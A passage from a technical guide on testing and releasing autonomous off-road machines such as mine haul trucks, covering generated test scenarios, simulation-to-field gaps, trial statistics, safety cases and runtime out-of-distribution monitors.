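If three million random runs produce no failures, we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability in the simulator is below one in a million. A search that finds no failures doesn't support any such bound, because we don't know how likely it was to find a failure that existed.

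The two tasks work best in sequence. Once a search has found where the truck fails, the team can use importance sampling around those conditions to estimate how often the failure would occur. If the team fixes the failure straight away, it may not need the estimate.

### Generated scenarios

A covering array or an optimiser can only vary factors that somebody has listed, so it cannot produce a burst pipe above the ramp if nobody listed one. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to propose scenarios.

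When a language model writes test scenarios, its code has to run in the simulator and match the hazard described. Chandra Shekar and Arab had a language model turn written descriptions of hazards into simulator code. Across 200 scenarios, 94.2% of the code compiled and 91.5% matched the description. Without a check, roughly one scenario in twelve would have tested something other than the intended hazard, and passing it would have been misleading.

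#### Language-model agents

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used two language models on a laptop to test a simulated robot in a circular room. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around the wall in order without hitting obstacles. One model generated layouts, and the other criticised them for the first to revise. The simulator ran each layout 50 times. If the robot completed the task 45 times or fewer, had more than 24 collisions or reached less than three-quarters of the tiles, the program prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompted for something new.

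One study compared 512 generated layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The generated layouts caused more collisions and fewer completed runs, but covered less of the room. The model favored circles, arcs and blocking lines, and usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, while the random layouts varied both numbers. Some of the extra difficulty could therefore come from the number of obstacles rather than their placement. A fairer baseline would place ten obstacles and twenty tiles at random.

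The realism checks consisted of written rules, the second model's criticism and a check of the data format, but some layouts still exceeded the limit of ten obstacles. A layout's description was not a good guide to its difficulty either. One layout described as blocking the most direct routes caused no collisions, timeouts or wrong tiles in 50 runs.

Hodge and colleagues tabulated two triggering conditions from the 512 layouts: dense clusters of obstacles near the start, and blocked tiles that forced the robot to reverse without a rear sensor. They did not count the distinct failures in the random sets, so we can't tell from the experiment which approach finds more kinds of failure. They recommend using both, which seems right given how narrow the generated layouts were.

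#### Scenarios based on observed failures

SPHINX, a system developed by Do and colleagues, runs a driving network in a road simulator and looks for moments when the network relies on irrelevant parts of the image, or when its control outputs are uncertain or change abruptly. A model that handles images and text then diagnoses the problem. In one case, an oncoming car was visible, but the network kept its throttle open and steered almost straight until the last frame. A language model writes new scenarios that should cause the same problem, and the researchers retrain the network on them.

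Each scenario has to pass three filters: the simulator can run it, the motion is physically possible, and the other traffic obeys the rules. The third filter excludes collisions that no driver could avoid. A further check rejects scenarios that no longer provoke the diagnosed failure. The physical filter also discards runs with an unintended loss of traction or a rollover, unless these match the diagnosis. It would need changing for off-road work, because those may be the failures a team is looking for on a wet haul road.

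Do and colleagues tested four driving networks on five types of dangerous situation, such as a sudden cut-in or a wrong-way driver:

| Training scenarios | Average success rate across the four networks |
|---|---|
| None added | 22–37% |
| From ChatScene, a language-model generator | 42–54% |
| From LLM-Attacker, an adversarial generator | 58–70% |
| From SPHINX | 86–93% |

The gains are large, but the test combined critical scenarios from all the generators, including SPHINX itself. A network trained on one generator's scenarios may do better on tests in the same style. Scenarios from a generator that none of the networks had trained on would give a fairer comparison. Do and colleagues also measured success rates rather than how many distinct failures SPHINX found, so the result supports using SPHINX to generate training data more than using it to search for failures.

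#### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts a machine's next sensor readings from its current readings and actions. It could replace much of the work of building a simulated quarry by hand.

In *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025) prepared scenes for models of this kind. They used a language model to describe real road scenes in five layers, similar to those Fraunhofer IESE recommends for operating limits but without digital information. The language model then rewrote one layer at a time, for example by adding an unusual object to the road. Keeping most of each scene real makes it more plausible but doesn't guarantee that the new part fits. They scored the edited scenes on how much these differed from each other and from the real scenes. Neither score involves driving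 through the scene, so they didn't count failures.

An unusual scene is also not necessarily a hard one. Any truck that stops for large objects will stop for a piano on a haul road, while a slightly damp ramp, though ordinary, may be much more dangerous.

World models predict least reliably where their training data are thin, which is a particular weakness in failure search. If no recording shows a truck sliding on wet clay, a model may predict that the truck stops normally. A search program could also find a "failure" that is really an error in the world model. To test for missed failures, a team could keep recordings of real slides out of the training data, start the model just before each slide with the same steering and braking, and check whether it predicts the slide.

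### Systematic and random failures

One run is not enough to tell whether a failure will recur, however the scenario was generated. Pasch and colleagues simulated a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, on five indoor maps. They varied the map, route, obstacles, sensor noise and software settings to create 5,480 configurations, and scheduled 20 runs of each.

One set of tests checked whether the robot kept a safe distance from boxes. A second added noise to its laser scans or dropped some of the messages, to see whether the robot lost track of its position. The third measured how far it strayed from the planned path.

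| Test set | Failed runs | Share of failures from configurations that failed every time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 10,065 of 25,966 (39%) | 94% |
| Degraded sensing | 5,409 of 31,450 (17%) | 33% |
| Path accuracy | 609 of 32,323 (2%) | 35% |

Most of the distance failures were systematic. When there were many boxes, or when one appeared in its path, the robot came too close every time. An engineer can replay such a case to look for the cause. Failures with degraded sensing more often depended on chance, so a single replay without a failure would prove little.

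Twenty runs separate these two kinds fairly well. If a configuration fails all 20, its true failure probability is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. If it passes all 20, the probability could still be as high as 14%, so 20 clean runs don't rule out a failure that occurs one time in fifty.

A systematic failure may also mean that the task is impossible. If a box leaves less room than the required safety margin, every robot will fail. A team can check for this by giving a simple planner perfect knowledge of the scene and seeing whether it finds a safe path or stops in time.

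The totals omit failures at startup, when the robot crashed or stopped before moving, because Pasch and colleagues considered these unrelated to its navigation software. Nearly a fifth of the scheduled runs are missing from the three sets, presumably for this reason. Leaving out startup failures is reasonable when comparing navigation results, but a release team would still need to know whether the simulator or the robot caused the crashes.

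The percentages come from indoor navigation around boxes and walls, so they don't indicate what share of a tractor's failures would be systematic. Pasch and colleagues also list comparison with real-world tests as future work. Repeating each configuration also applies to outdoor machines, probably with more runs, since wind, dust and loose ground make the results more random.

### The gap between simulation and the field

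Indoors, a flat floor and solid walls are fairly easy to simulate. Outdoors, the ground yields, and obstacles may bend or drift away:

- **Soil and mud.** A wheel sinks, slips and leaves a rut that changes the next pass. Mud also sticks to the machine. Carruth and colleagues say that simulators built on game engines, such as CARLA and AirSim, can't accurately reproduce the contact between tyre and soil.
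- **Dust.** A lidar pulse can bounce off a dust cloud instead of the vehicle behind it. How much dust a truck raises depends on its speed, the wind and the dampness of the road.
- **Vegetation.** A lidar beam widens with distance and can hit several leaves at once, which game-engine simulators ignore. The machine can also push through tall grass but not through a stump hidden in it, so the simulator needs to model what gives way.

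Carruth and colleagues used an off-road simulator that models rain, dust, soft soil and the spread of lidar beams. They compared its results with those of a real vehicle that had to steer around a cardboard box between two fences. The vehicle made 50 runs on a gravel road at each of four speeds. Its average speeds matched the simulation well, and its paths were similar in shape to the simulated ones.

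The real vehicle failed in 12 of the 200 gravel runs, by the totals given for each speed, while the simulated vehicle never failed. The main cause appeared to be satellite receivers that sometimes calculated the wrong heading at startup, sending the vehicle towards a ditch. The simulator did not include this fault, so no search method could have found the failure there.

Part of the agreement on gravel also came from adjusting the simulator after the real runs. At the lowest speed, the real vehicle passed the box on the left in 48 of 50 runs. The researchers suspected a slight misalignment of the receivers and added it to the simulation, where the vehicle then also passed on the left in 48 of 50 runs. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the simulator would have predicted the preference beforehand.

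On a recently tilled rice field, the simulator overestimated how fast the vehicle could go. Its soil equations came from undisturbed ground. In the field, the wheels cut ruts 8 to 15 cm deep, which guided the vehicle along the same path each time, and the vehicle picked up as much as 45 kg of mud. The test ended early because the field dried out in summer, after 50 runs at the lowest speed and only four at higher speeds. Neither the real nor the simulated vehicle failed on soft soil, but four runs are far too few to judge the higher speeds. Carruth and colleagues could not reproduce their simulated rain and dust in the field, so those results remain unchecked.

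### Checking a simulated failure on a real machine

Suppose a search finds that a loaded truck on a damp ramp hits a vehicle parked behind a dust cloud. The team should first repeat the run with small changes. If the collision disappears when the simulator calculates motion in steps of 5 milliseconds instead of 10, it is probably a simulation error. A second simulator with a different tyre model provides a stronger check, as long as the two don't share soil equations.

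Next, the team can test the parts separately. It can park a vehicle behind real dust and record the distance at which the truck's sensors detect it. A driver can measure braking distance on the damp ramp with no obstacle present. If the simulator predicted detection at 40 m and the real sensors detect the vehicle at 70 m, the simulated crash may never happen in practice. These distances are more informative than a pass or fail because they show which part of the simulation is wrong.

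The team should stage the whole event only after that, with a soft dummy in place of the vehicle, room to run off, a low starting speed and an operator ready to stop the truck. It should measure the moisture, grip and dust during each run and enter those values into the simulator. Otherwise the truck might pass only because the ramp was drier than the simulated one.

The number of real trials needed to check a predicted failure depends on how often it should occur. If the simulator predicts a collision in 90% of runs and the real truck stops safely three times in a row under the same conditions, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a correct prediction would give that result only one time in a thousand (0.1³). If the simulator predicts a collision in 5% of runs, three safe stops are likely. Carruth and colleagues concluded that even 50 trials are too few to measure failure rates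 below 5% precisely.

The team should also stage some situations that the simulated truck handled safely. Testing only the simulated failures can expose false alarms, but not failures that the simulator missed, such as the wrong heading on the gravel road.

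## Field trials and the decision to release

Field trials can expose faults that a simulator misses, and they show how often a machine fails in real work. They also put people and equipment at risk, so a team should start where a failure would do little damage and give the machine more freedom as the evidence improves.

### Stages of a trial

For a haul truck, the stages might look like this (the figures are only examples):

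| Stage | What limits the harm | What the team learns | When the truck moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed site | No people, soft dummies, room to run off | Whether the truck obeys its operating limits and stops in staged emergencies | It passes every test case from the hazard analysis, empty and full |
| Supervised work | A trained driver in the cab | How often a person has to step in on ordinary shifts, and why | 2,000 hours without an intervention that prevented a collision |
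| Limited unsupervised work | A closed zone, low speed, few trucks, a remote stop | Whether the truck copes with nobody aboard | Each new condition needs its own approval |

On a closed site, a team can repeat a rare event, such as a vehicle pulling out from behind a stockpile, as often as it likes. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) caution that proving grounds for cars are much simpler than real roads, and that testers can't reproduce the weather.

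Supervised work adds real traffic and weather, but the driver's interventions hide what the truck would have done. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes how car developers analyse each intervention afterwards to judge whether a crash would have followed. The driver may also do small jobs that nobody logs, such as wiping a lens or noticing a hot smell. Removing the driver is therefore itself a change in conditions, and it should happen on the truck's easiest roads.

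The team should also add new conditions one at a time. If a truck goes straight from dry days to wet nights and starts to fail, the team can't tell whether water or darkness caused the failures. It should test wet days and dry nights first, then wet nights, because the two conditions may interact. Testimony published by RAND (2018) similarly recommends that regulators allow wider use of driverless cars as the cars meet stricter safety criteria.

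### Seeking out hard conditions

A field trial accumulates hours in easy conditions faster than in rare, difficult ones. If damp ramps make up 1% of a truck's work, 2,000 hours of ordinary operation include only 20 on damp ramps. A team can get those 20 hours in three days by wetting the ramps with a water truck.

The failure rate from such a trial will be higher than in ordinary work, so the team has to correct it. If damp ramps make up 1% of normal driving, two failures in 100 hours on them add one failure per 5,000 hours to the overall rate. This correction is importance sampling again, now applied to a field trial. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that used it to justify a shorter road test. The right weights are hard to work out because a route has so many features, and failures may cluster on a road without being caused by it. They make an exception for hours when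 the system is certain to be inactive, which a team can safely leave out.

Until someone solves this, the simplest course is for the team to keep two logs. It can use a log of ordinary work shifts to estimate failure rates, and a log of trials in hard conditions to find failures and fix them.

### The rule of three

If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives

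$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. The same rule applies to operating hours if failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. To show that a machine has less than one serious failure per 100,000 hours, a team needs about 300,000 hours without one. Fifty machines each working 2,000 hours a year would take three years to reach that total.

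Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing that they are 20% safer, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common events need far less driving, so showing that driverless cars do no worse on reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles without one, or about a month.

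The rule of three gives the shortest possible test, and a good machine can easily fail it. A machine with half the permitted failure rate would still expect 1.5 serious failures in 300,000 hours. Allowing for some failures makes the test fairer but longer:

| Serious failures allowed | Hours needed | Time for 50 machines | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
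| 0 | 300,000 | 3.0 years | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 4.7 years | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 6.3 years | 39% | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it plans for no failures but switches to the second row after having one, and continues to 474,000 hours, a machine exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues name a sequential test as the proper alternative. It lets a team check the result as data arrive, but a good machine will often fail if the test is set up to finish as early as the zero-failure test.

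Teams can also shorten the test by accepting less confidence. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, uses the same formula with 67% confidence in an example about unwanted automatic braking. For the haul trucks, that level would cut the test from 300,000 hours to about 111,000, but a truck exactly at the limit would pass one time in three.

The limit itself may be uncertain. The standard's example takes it from national traffic statistics, but a mine has much less data. If its manned trucks had three serious collisions in 600,000 hours, the best estimate is 0.5 per 100,000 hours, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.5.

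#### What the clean hours cover

An engineer on a safety mailing list calculated that 100 cars could match the human crash rate on paper after 10,000 miles each. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) added that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for the human drivers. That condition is hard to meet off-road. If 5% of the 300,000 hours are wet, those 15,000 hours show only that the trucks fail less than once per 5,000 wet hours. A trial run in a dry year would support no claim about rain.

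Hours without a failure also count as evidence only for the version of the machine that was tested. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change can shift a system's behaviour considerably, so in principle each update restarts the count, and a fleet updated monthly would never accumulate enough hours. Developers commonly replay recorded sensor data through the new software instead. This can work for a change in perception software if the sensors stay the same, but it is weaker evidence for a change in braking, because the recorded data don't change when the machine brakes differently.

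#### Getting by with fewer hours

A team can count a more frequent event that sometimes leads to a serious accident. Suppose a truck sometimes brakes too late, someone is in its path in one of every 20 such cases, and half of those people can't get clear. One serious accident per 100,000 hours then corresponds to one late braking per 2,500 hours, and 7,500 hours without a late braking would be enough. Fifty machines could log those hours in a month.

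This calculation assumes that the one in 20 figure is right. If trucks brake late mostly in dust, and dust is thickest where other vehicles are working, the true share will be higher. ISO 21448 permits this kind of calculation, and Betschinske and colleagues rate it favorably, but they point out that the usual version ignores how uncertain each probability is.

Engineers can also estimate collision rates from near misses. They record how close the machine came to a collision in each one, fit a curve to the closest approaches and extend it to zero distance. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies of ordinary driving in which this method predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from much less driving than the rule of three would need. The predictions depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

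Bayesian methods combine test data with a prior belief about the failure rate, and the choice of prior can make the test look shorter than it is. With a flat prior, the team still needs 300,000 clean hours. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, it needs only 192,000, although there is no additional evidence that the trucks are safe. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to derive a better one from expert knowledge or data from an earlier model.

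### Estimating what the trials have missed

A record without serious failures is little help in predicting which kinds of trouble are still to come. The smaller events in the log, such as interventions, needless stops and wrong turns, are more useful. Suppose ordinary shifts have produced 400 of these events, and the team has sorted them by cause into failure categories. Eighteen categories occurred once and nine occurred twice.

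The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the probability that the next event belongs to a new category, is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{18}{400} = 4.5\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of categories seen exactly once and $n$ the number of events. To see why, take one event out of the log and ask whether its category still appears among the other 399. It is missing only if that event was the sole example, which is true of 18 events in 400. *On species richness and rarefaction* gives the formal version, in which the expected value of $f_1/n$ equals $\sum p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. That is the earlier formula for unseen mass after $n-1$ events, but the team no longer has to assume how common the rare types are. With only 18 such categories, the estimate is still rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

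The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the number of categories not yet seen:

$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{18^2}{2\times 9} = 18$$

Here $f_2$ is the number of categories seen twice. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean $\lambda$ for every category, $f_2/f_1$ would be $\lambda/2$ and $f_1/f_0$ would be $\lambda$. In this log $f_2/f_1$ is a half, so $\lambda$ is 1 and $f_0$ equals $f_1$. Real categories differ in frequency, which makes $f_0$ larger, so the team should expect at least 18 unseen categories. A version of the estimate corrected for small counts, $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, gives about 15.

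The figure of 18 is a minimum, and the true number could be several times higher. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, tested 20 methods on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. Chao1 was among the more accurate of the simple methods, but it greatly underestimated the number of species when the sample was only 1 to 5% of the population or when many species were rare. A trial log is also a small sample of a machine's working life, and its rare categories are the ones that worry people.

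#### When the estimate stops applying

Both formulas assume that future events will arise under the same conditions as past ones. Suppose the 400 events come from a dry summer, and then the rains start. At 4.5%, about two of the next 40 events should fall in new categories. If ten do, the unseen mass in the wet season is nearer 25%. Pooling the two seasons would hide this increase. If those ten categories each occurred once and nothing else changed, the combined estimate would be 28/440, or 6.4%. Ecologists split their data to deal with the same problem. *The Herpetofauna Present in the Province of Pastaza in Ecuador*, a survey of amphibians and reptiles, calculates the figure separately for each habitat, and *Spatiotemporal distribution, abundance, diversity and risk of human exposure*, on sand flies in Belize, checks how complete its samples are across sites and seasons. A mine should likewise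 make a separate estimate for each pit and season.

The way a team defines its categories can change the answer even more. If it merges slipping on clay, gravel and spilled oil into "loss of grip", three rare categories become one common one. Coarser labels might leave six categories seen once and six seen twice, which gives an unseen mass of 1.5% and three missing categories from the same 400 events. If the team instead called every event unique, the unseen mass would be 100%, and the corrected Chao1 formula would give 79,800 missing categories. Immunologists make a similar choice when they decide which cells count as one family, the subject of *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*.

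Events should share a category only if one remedy would deal with all of them. The team should write down the category definitions before the trial, have two people sort the events separately, and report how much the resulting estimates differ.

Mistakes in the rare categories distort the estimates most, because both formulas depend on those categories. Schmitz and Rahmann explain that microbiome analysts often delete species seen once because many are sequencing errors, and the estimates then stop working. The same thing happens when an engineer files one-off events under "sensor glitch, ignore". If a dust storm makes 30 trucks stop at once, counting the stops as 30 events raises $n$ and wrongly lowers the estimate, because the team has learned about only one storm.

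### Combining the evidence

Suppose the 400 events came from 20,000 supervised hours on dry roads, with no serious failures. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that the trucks have fewer than one serious failure per 6,700 hours, but that upper limit is fifteen times the target rate.

Events in the log occurred once every 50 hours, and 4.5% of future events should be of a new kind, so a new category will turn up about every 1,100 hours. If one in 50 of these unfamiliar events were serious with no driver aboard, these alone would cause a serious failure about every 56,000 hours. At that rate, the trucks would miss the target even if engineers had fixed every category in the log. The one-in-50 figure is a guess, and even if none of the 18 one-off events would have been serious, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 15% of such events are.

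The team can't approve the whole fleet on this evidence, but it might approve ten trucks on surveyed dry roads, in a zone closed to people and manned vehicles. Closing the zone keeps people out of the way of a truck that brakes late, so it reduces the risk far more quickly than extra test hours would. But the safety of the release then depends on the gates and tag readers, which need their own tests.

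| Evidence | Needed for the limited release | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A tested constraint for every listed hazard | No way to tell when rain has wet the ramp |
| Simulation | Field checks of predicted failures and of some predicted safe runs | An unexplained gap between real and simulated braking distances |
| Trials in hard conditions | Safe stops at the edge of each operating limit | Any failure inside the limits |
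| Ordinary hours | No serious failures, with the upper bound stated | One serious failure |
| Event log | A harmless outcome without a driver for each category seen once | New categories arriving faster than the estimate |

A strong result in one row shouldn't offset a failure in another. If a real truck slides past its stopping point, a million safe simulated runs don't make up for it, because the slide is evidence that the simulator is wrong. The team should agree on the table before the trial, because afterwards a manager with a launch date can find reasons to excuse almost any single event.

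Even a careful team will approve a machine with undiscovered hazards. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that when triggering conditions have a long tail of rare types, finding enough of them before release may be too expensive. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires a field monitoring plan to be in place before release. The approval should therefore state the conditions for withdrawing it. For example, the ten trucks could return to supervised work if three new categories appear in one week, which would happen in fewer than 1% of weeks if the 4.5% were right.

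### UL 4600 and fixed pass marks

Some approvals in the table above depend on checking a result against a number, while others depend on someone judging an argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, takes the second approach. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence.

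For the wet ramp, the claim might be that a truck can always stop within the clear distance ahead. The argument would be that the ramp closes whenever it is wet and reopens only after a braking test. The evidence would include the spray-valve tests and the measured stopping distances. An assessor should ask about water that doesn't come from the valve. UL Standards & Engagement similarly asks what happens when mud covers a sensor on a road truck.

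UL's standard sets no acceptable level of risk, no pass or fail criteria for safety and no benchmark for road tests. Assessors check whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed, and the developer must keep a log of hazards. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL issued the first edition for light vehicles, according to slides by Koopman (2020), so a mine would have to adapt it. The text on GlobalSpec does include unstructured environments unless the safety case excludes them, which suits outdoor work, and it requires developers to deal with incomplete training data and imprecise simulations.

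With a fixed pass mark, the machine has to achieve a set result, such as 300,000 hours without a serious failure or a safe stop in each of 50 staged scenarios. A regulator can then compare two manufacturers' results without following a long argument about software. The main complaint against safety cases is that the developer chooses the claims, the evidence and the level of risk it considers acceptable. Even a complete, well-written case can be wrong, and the developer has every reason to look for support rather than counterexamples. An assessor who has never worked in a pit may not notice that the case omits rain.

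Supporters of safety cases can reply that a pass mark invites developers to tune the machine to the test. Once the 50 scenarios are public, good results in them show little about how the machine would handle others. The pass marks that would matter most are also impractical, as the three years for 50 trucks show. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough in scenario tests, and ISO 21448 does not set one either. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard requires the chance of meeting an unknown dangerous scenario to be "sufficiently small" and suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk.

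The case against relying on pass marks alone is stronger for off-road machines, because one number can't suit both a tractor on flat stubble and a loaded truck on a clay ramp. Still, the complaint that developers judge their own work is fair. UL 4600 allows a remedy, since it doesn't stop a developer from putting numbers in the safety case. A mine could require its supplier to state, before the trial, the permitted failure rate, the confidence level, the rules for sorting events and the results that would stop the release. An outside assessor would then judge whether those numbers suit the site, and the supplier couldn't change them after seeing the data.

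## Detecting unfamiliar conditions while the machine works

Even a well-tested truck will meet hazards that testing missed. A runtime monitor is software that checks a working system for signs that its output is unreliable. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check. Some check whether conditions are within the system's operating limits, for example with a rain gauge or a tilt sensor. Others compare the sensor data with the training data, or look for signs of a mistake inside the network and in its output. A truck needs more than one kind, because rain on a clay track can exceed the operating limit while the camera image still looks ordinary.

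### Signals that detectors use

The simplest signal is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each label $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$c_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest share is too low. However, the shares depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 for "smooth", "puddle" and "obstacle" give "smooth" a share of 98%, and so do scores of 0, −4 and −5, although such low scores suggest that no label fits. The energy score, $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, also depends on how high the scores are. It is 5.0 for the first set and 0.02 for the second.

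A monitor can also measure how far an image lies from the training data in feature space, meaning the list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$ that the network computes from the image before choosing a label. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d = \sqrt{(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol\mu)}$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average of the training features and $\Sigma$ their covariance. A departure counts for more in a feature that hardly varied during training. A cheaper version stores the lowest and highest training value of each feature and flags anything outside that box. Guérin and colleagues found that such a box caught slightly more errors, 77% instead of 75%, if they built it without the training images that the network had got wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different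 check for aircraft: discard a prediction if the internal features it normally relies on are absent, however ordinary the image looks.

Networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is another signal. But if they all learned from dry-season images, they may all label a wet track "firm".

An autoencoder compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it learns only from training images, it should make larger errors when rebuilding unfamiliar ones. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) object in *Forecasting the Past* that this reconstruction error can reflect how complicated an input is rather than how unusual it is. Familiar gravel may be hard to rebuild, while unfamiliar flood water may be easy because its surface is smooth.

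Evidential networks output a prediction and the amount of evidence for it. Counts of 9 for "firm" and 1 for "soft" give the same 90% as counts of 900 and 100, but the smaller total indicates that the training data included little similar ground. Gradient-based detectors measure how strongly training on an input would change the network.

Language and vision-language models can be used to check whether a scene makes sense. A fallen "road closed" barrier and the tyre tracks around it are both familiar, but a person would want to know why the barrier had fallen. Hodge and colleagues describe AESOP, which compares a situation with earlier experience and uses a large language model to help identify the danger and select a fallback. In another experiment they review, a vision-language model recognised images from closely related but unfamiliar classes with over 90% accuracy, but the researchers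 had given it the names of those classes. A mine operator could not do that for a hazard nobody had thought of. Hodge and colleagues also warn that slight noise can make such models' accuracy collapse. Newer models may be less sensitive to noise, but a team should still test its own on dusty and blurred images.

### Detecting trouble from a robot's movement

A monitor can use the machine's motion instead of its camera images. In *Out-of-Distribution Behaviors in Dynamic Off-Road Autonomous Systems*, Caglar, Panicker and colleagues drove a 12 kg four-legged robot and a 4 kg robotic car by remote control over grass, dirt and marshy ground. They used video to label the moments when a robot slipped, got stuck, tipped over or otherwise behaved abnormally, then tried to detect those moments from its roll, pitch and yaw alone.

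Their moving-average method smoothed each angle over 300 measurements and flagged large departures from the mean. A variant flagged rapid changes in the smoothed angle. Isolation Forest splits the data at random again and again, and treats points that end up alone after few splits as unusual. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flags that are right, with recall $R$, the share of abnormal moments caught, as $2PR/(P+R)$:

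| Method | F1, legged robot | F1, small car |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Moving average | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Rate of change of the moving average | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Caglar and colleagues call the rate-of-change method and Isolation Forest strong baselines, which is fair for the legged robot, but every method did badly on the car. Judging from the scores for random guessing, roughly a third of the legged robot's moments were abnormal and about 5% of the car's were. Isolation Forest flagged a fixed 30% of each run, so on the car at most about one flag in six could be right. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified about 95% of the car's moments correctly, against 74% for Isolation Forest.

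Isolation Forest also analysed each run as a whole, so the test does not show how well it would work live. Like the wheel-slip measurements, movement data can reveal a slippery track that looks dry, but only once the machine is on it.

### Falling back on physics

A robot that avoids all unfamiliar ground may give up good routes. Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2025), in *PIETRA*, built a system that relies on what it has learned where the terrain is familiar and on simple physics where it is not. It predicts how much grip the robot will have and how far it will tilt. Each prediction is a probability distribution over 12 ranges of values, and the system blends the two sources:

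$$p = \frac{n_{\text{phys}}\,p_{\text{phys}} + n_{\text{learned}}\,p_{\text{learned}}}{n_{\text{phys}} + n_{\text{learned}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{phys}}$ is a small fixed weight, such as 12, and $n_{\text{learned}}$ is the network's evidence, which shrinks as the terrain becomes less like the training data. Suppose the network predicts that the robot will reach 90% of its commanded speed and the physics model predicts 40%. The blended average is about 90% when the evidence is 1,200 and 50% when it is 3.

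The physics model is deliberately crude. It assumes that grip falls linearly as dirt gets steeper or vegetation gets taller, and it calculates tilt from the height of the ground under each wheel. During training, a penalty also keeps the network's predictions close to those of the physics model.

In simulation, Cai and colleagues trained on gentler rocky maps and tested on rougher ones. PIETRA reached its goals more often and faster than the other methods. A network with only the training penalty navigated worse than the physics model alone, because its predictions became unreliable far from the training data.

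In the hardware test, a car 33 cm long learned from ten minutes of driving on flat concrete and turf, then had to cross an indoor arena containing a ramp and artificial bushes. In 20 runs per method, PIETRA failed once and the physics model failed four times. An earlier system that avoided unfamiliar terrain failed three times, each time because a wide detour took the car out of bounds.

There were too few runs to rank the methods with confidence. If five failures fell at random across two sets of 20 runs, a split of 4 to 1 or wider would occur about a third of the time. The arena also had motion-capture cameras to track the car, and the software identified vegetation by its green colour. Outdoors, PIETRA would still miss hidden moisture in a clay track, because the network would classify the track as familiar and the physics model does not include moisture.

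### Gradients in traffic prediction

The gradient-based detector from De Vita and colleagues concerns road traffic. It watches a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. The true future is not yet available, so the detector splits the recorded past in half and predicts the later half from the earlier one. It can then calculate the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ immediately. Its score is the size of the gradient at the input $h$ to the last layer:

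$$S = \lVert \nabla_h \mathcal{L} \rVert_2$$

On a dataset with unfamiliar cities and weather in its test set, the detector had an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar scene scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Using the loss itself as the score gave only 51%.

In a second dataset, De Vita and colleagues removed turns or fast driving from the training data. AUROC ranged from 70% to 79%, but results varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar scenes often had *smaller* gradients than the familiar ones. They attribute this to unstable training. A team using such a score would need labelled examples of unfamiliar scenes to find out whether a high or a low value should raise the alarm.

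The detector did best in a driving simulator, where it had to recognise collisions one second before they happened. At intersections it achieved 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for Isolation Forest. One second of warning is little help to a haul truck, which travels 8 m in that time at 30 km/h but needs about 17 m to stop on the dry ramp from the earlier example. On a mine road, the method might notice another vehicle moving strangely, but it would not detect soft ground.

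### Base rates and false alarms

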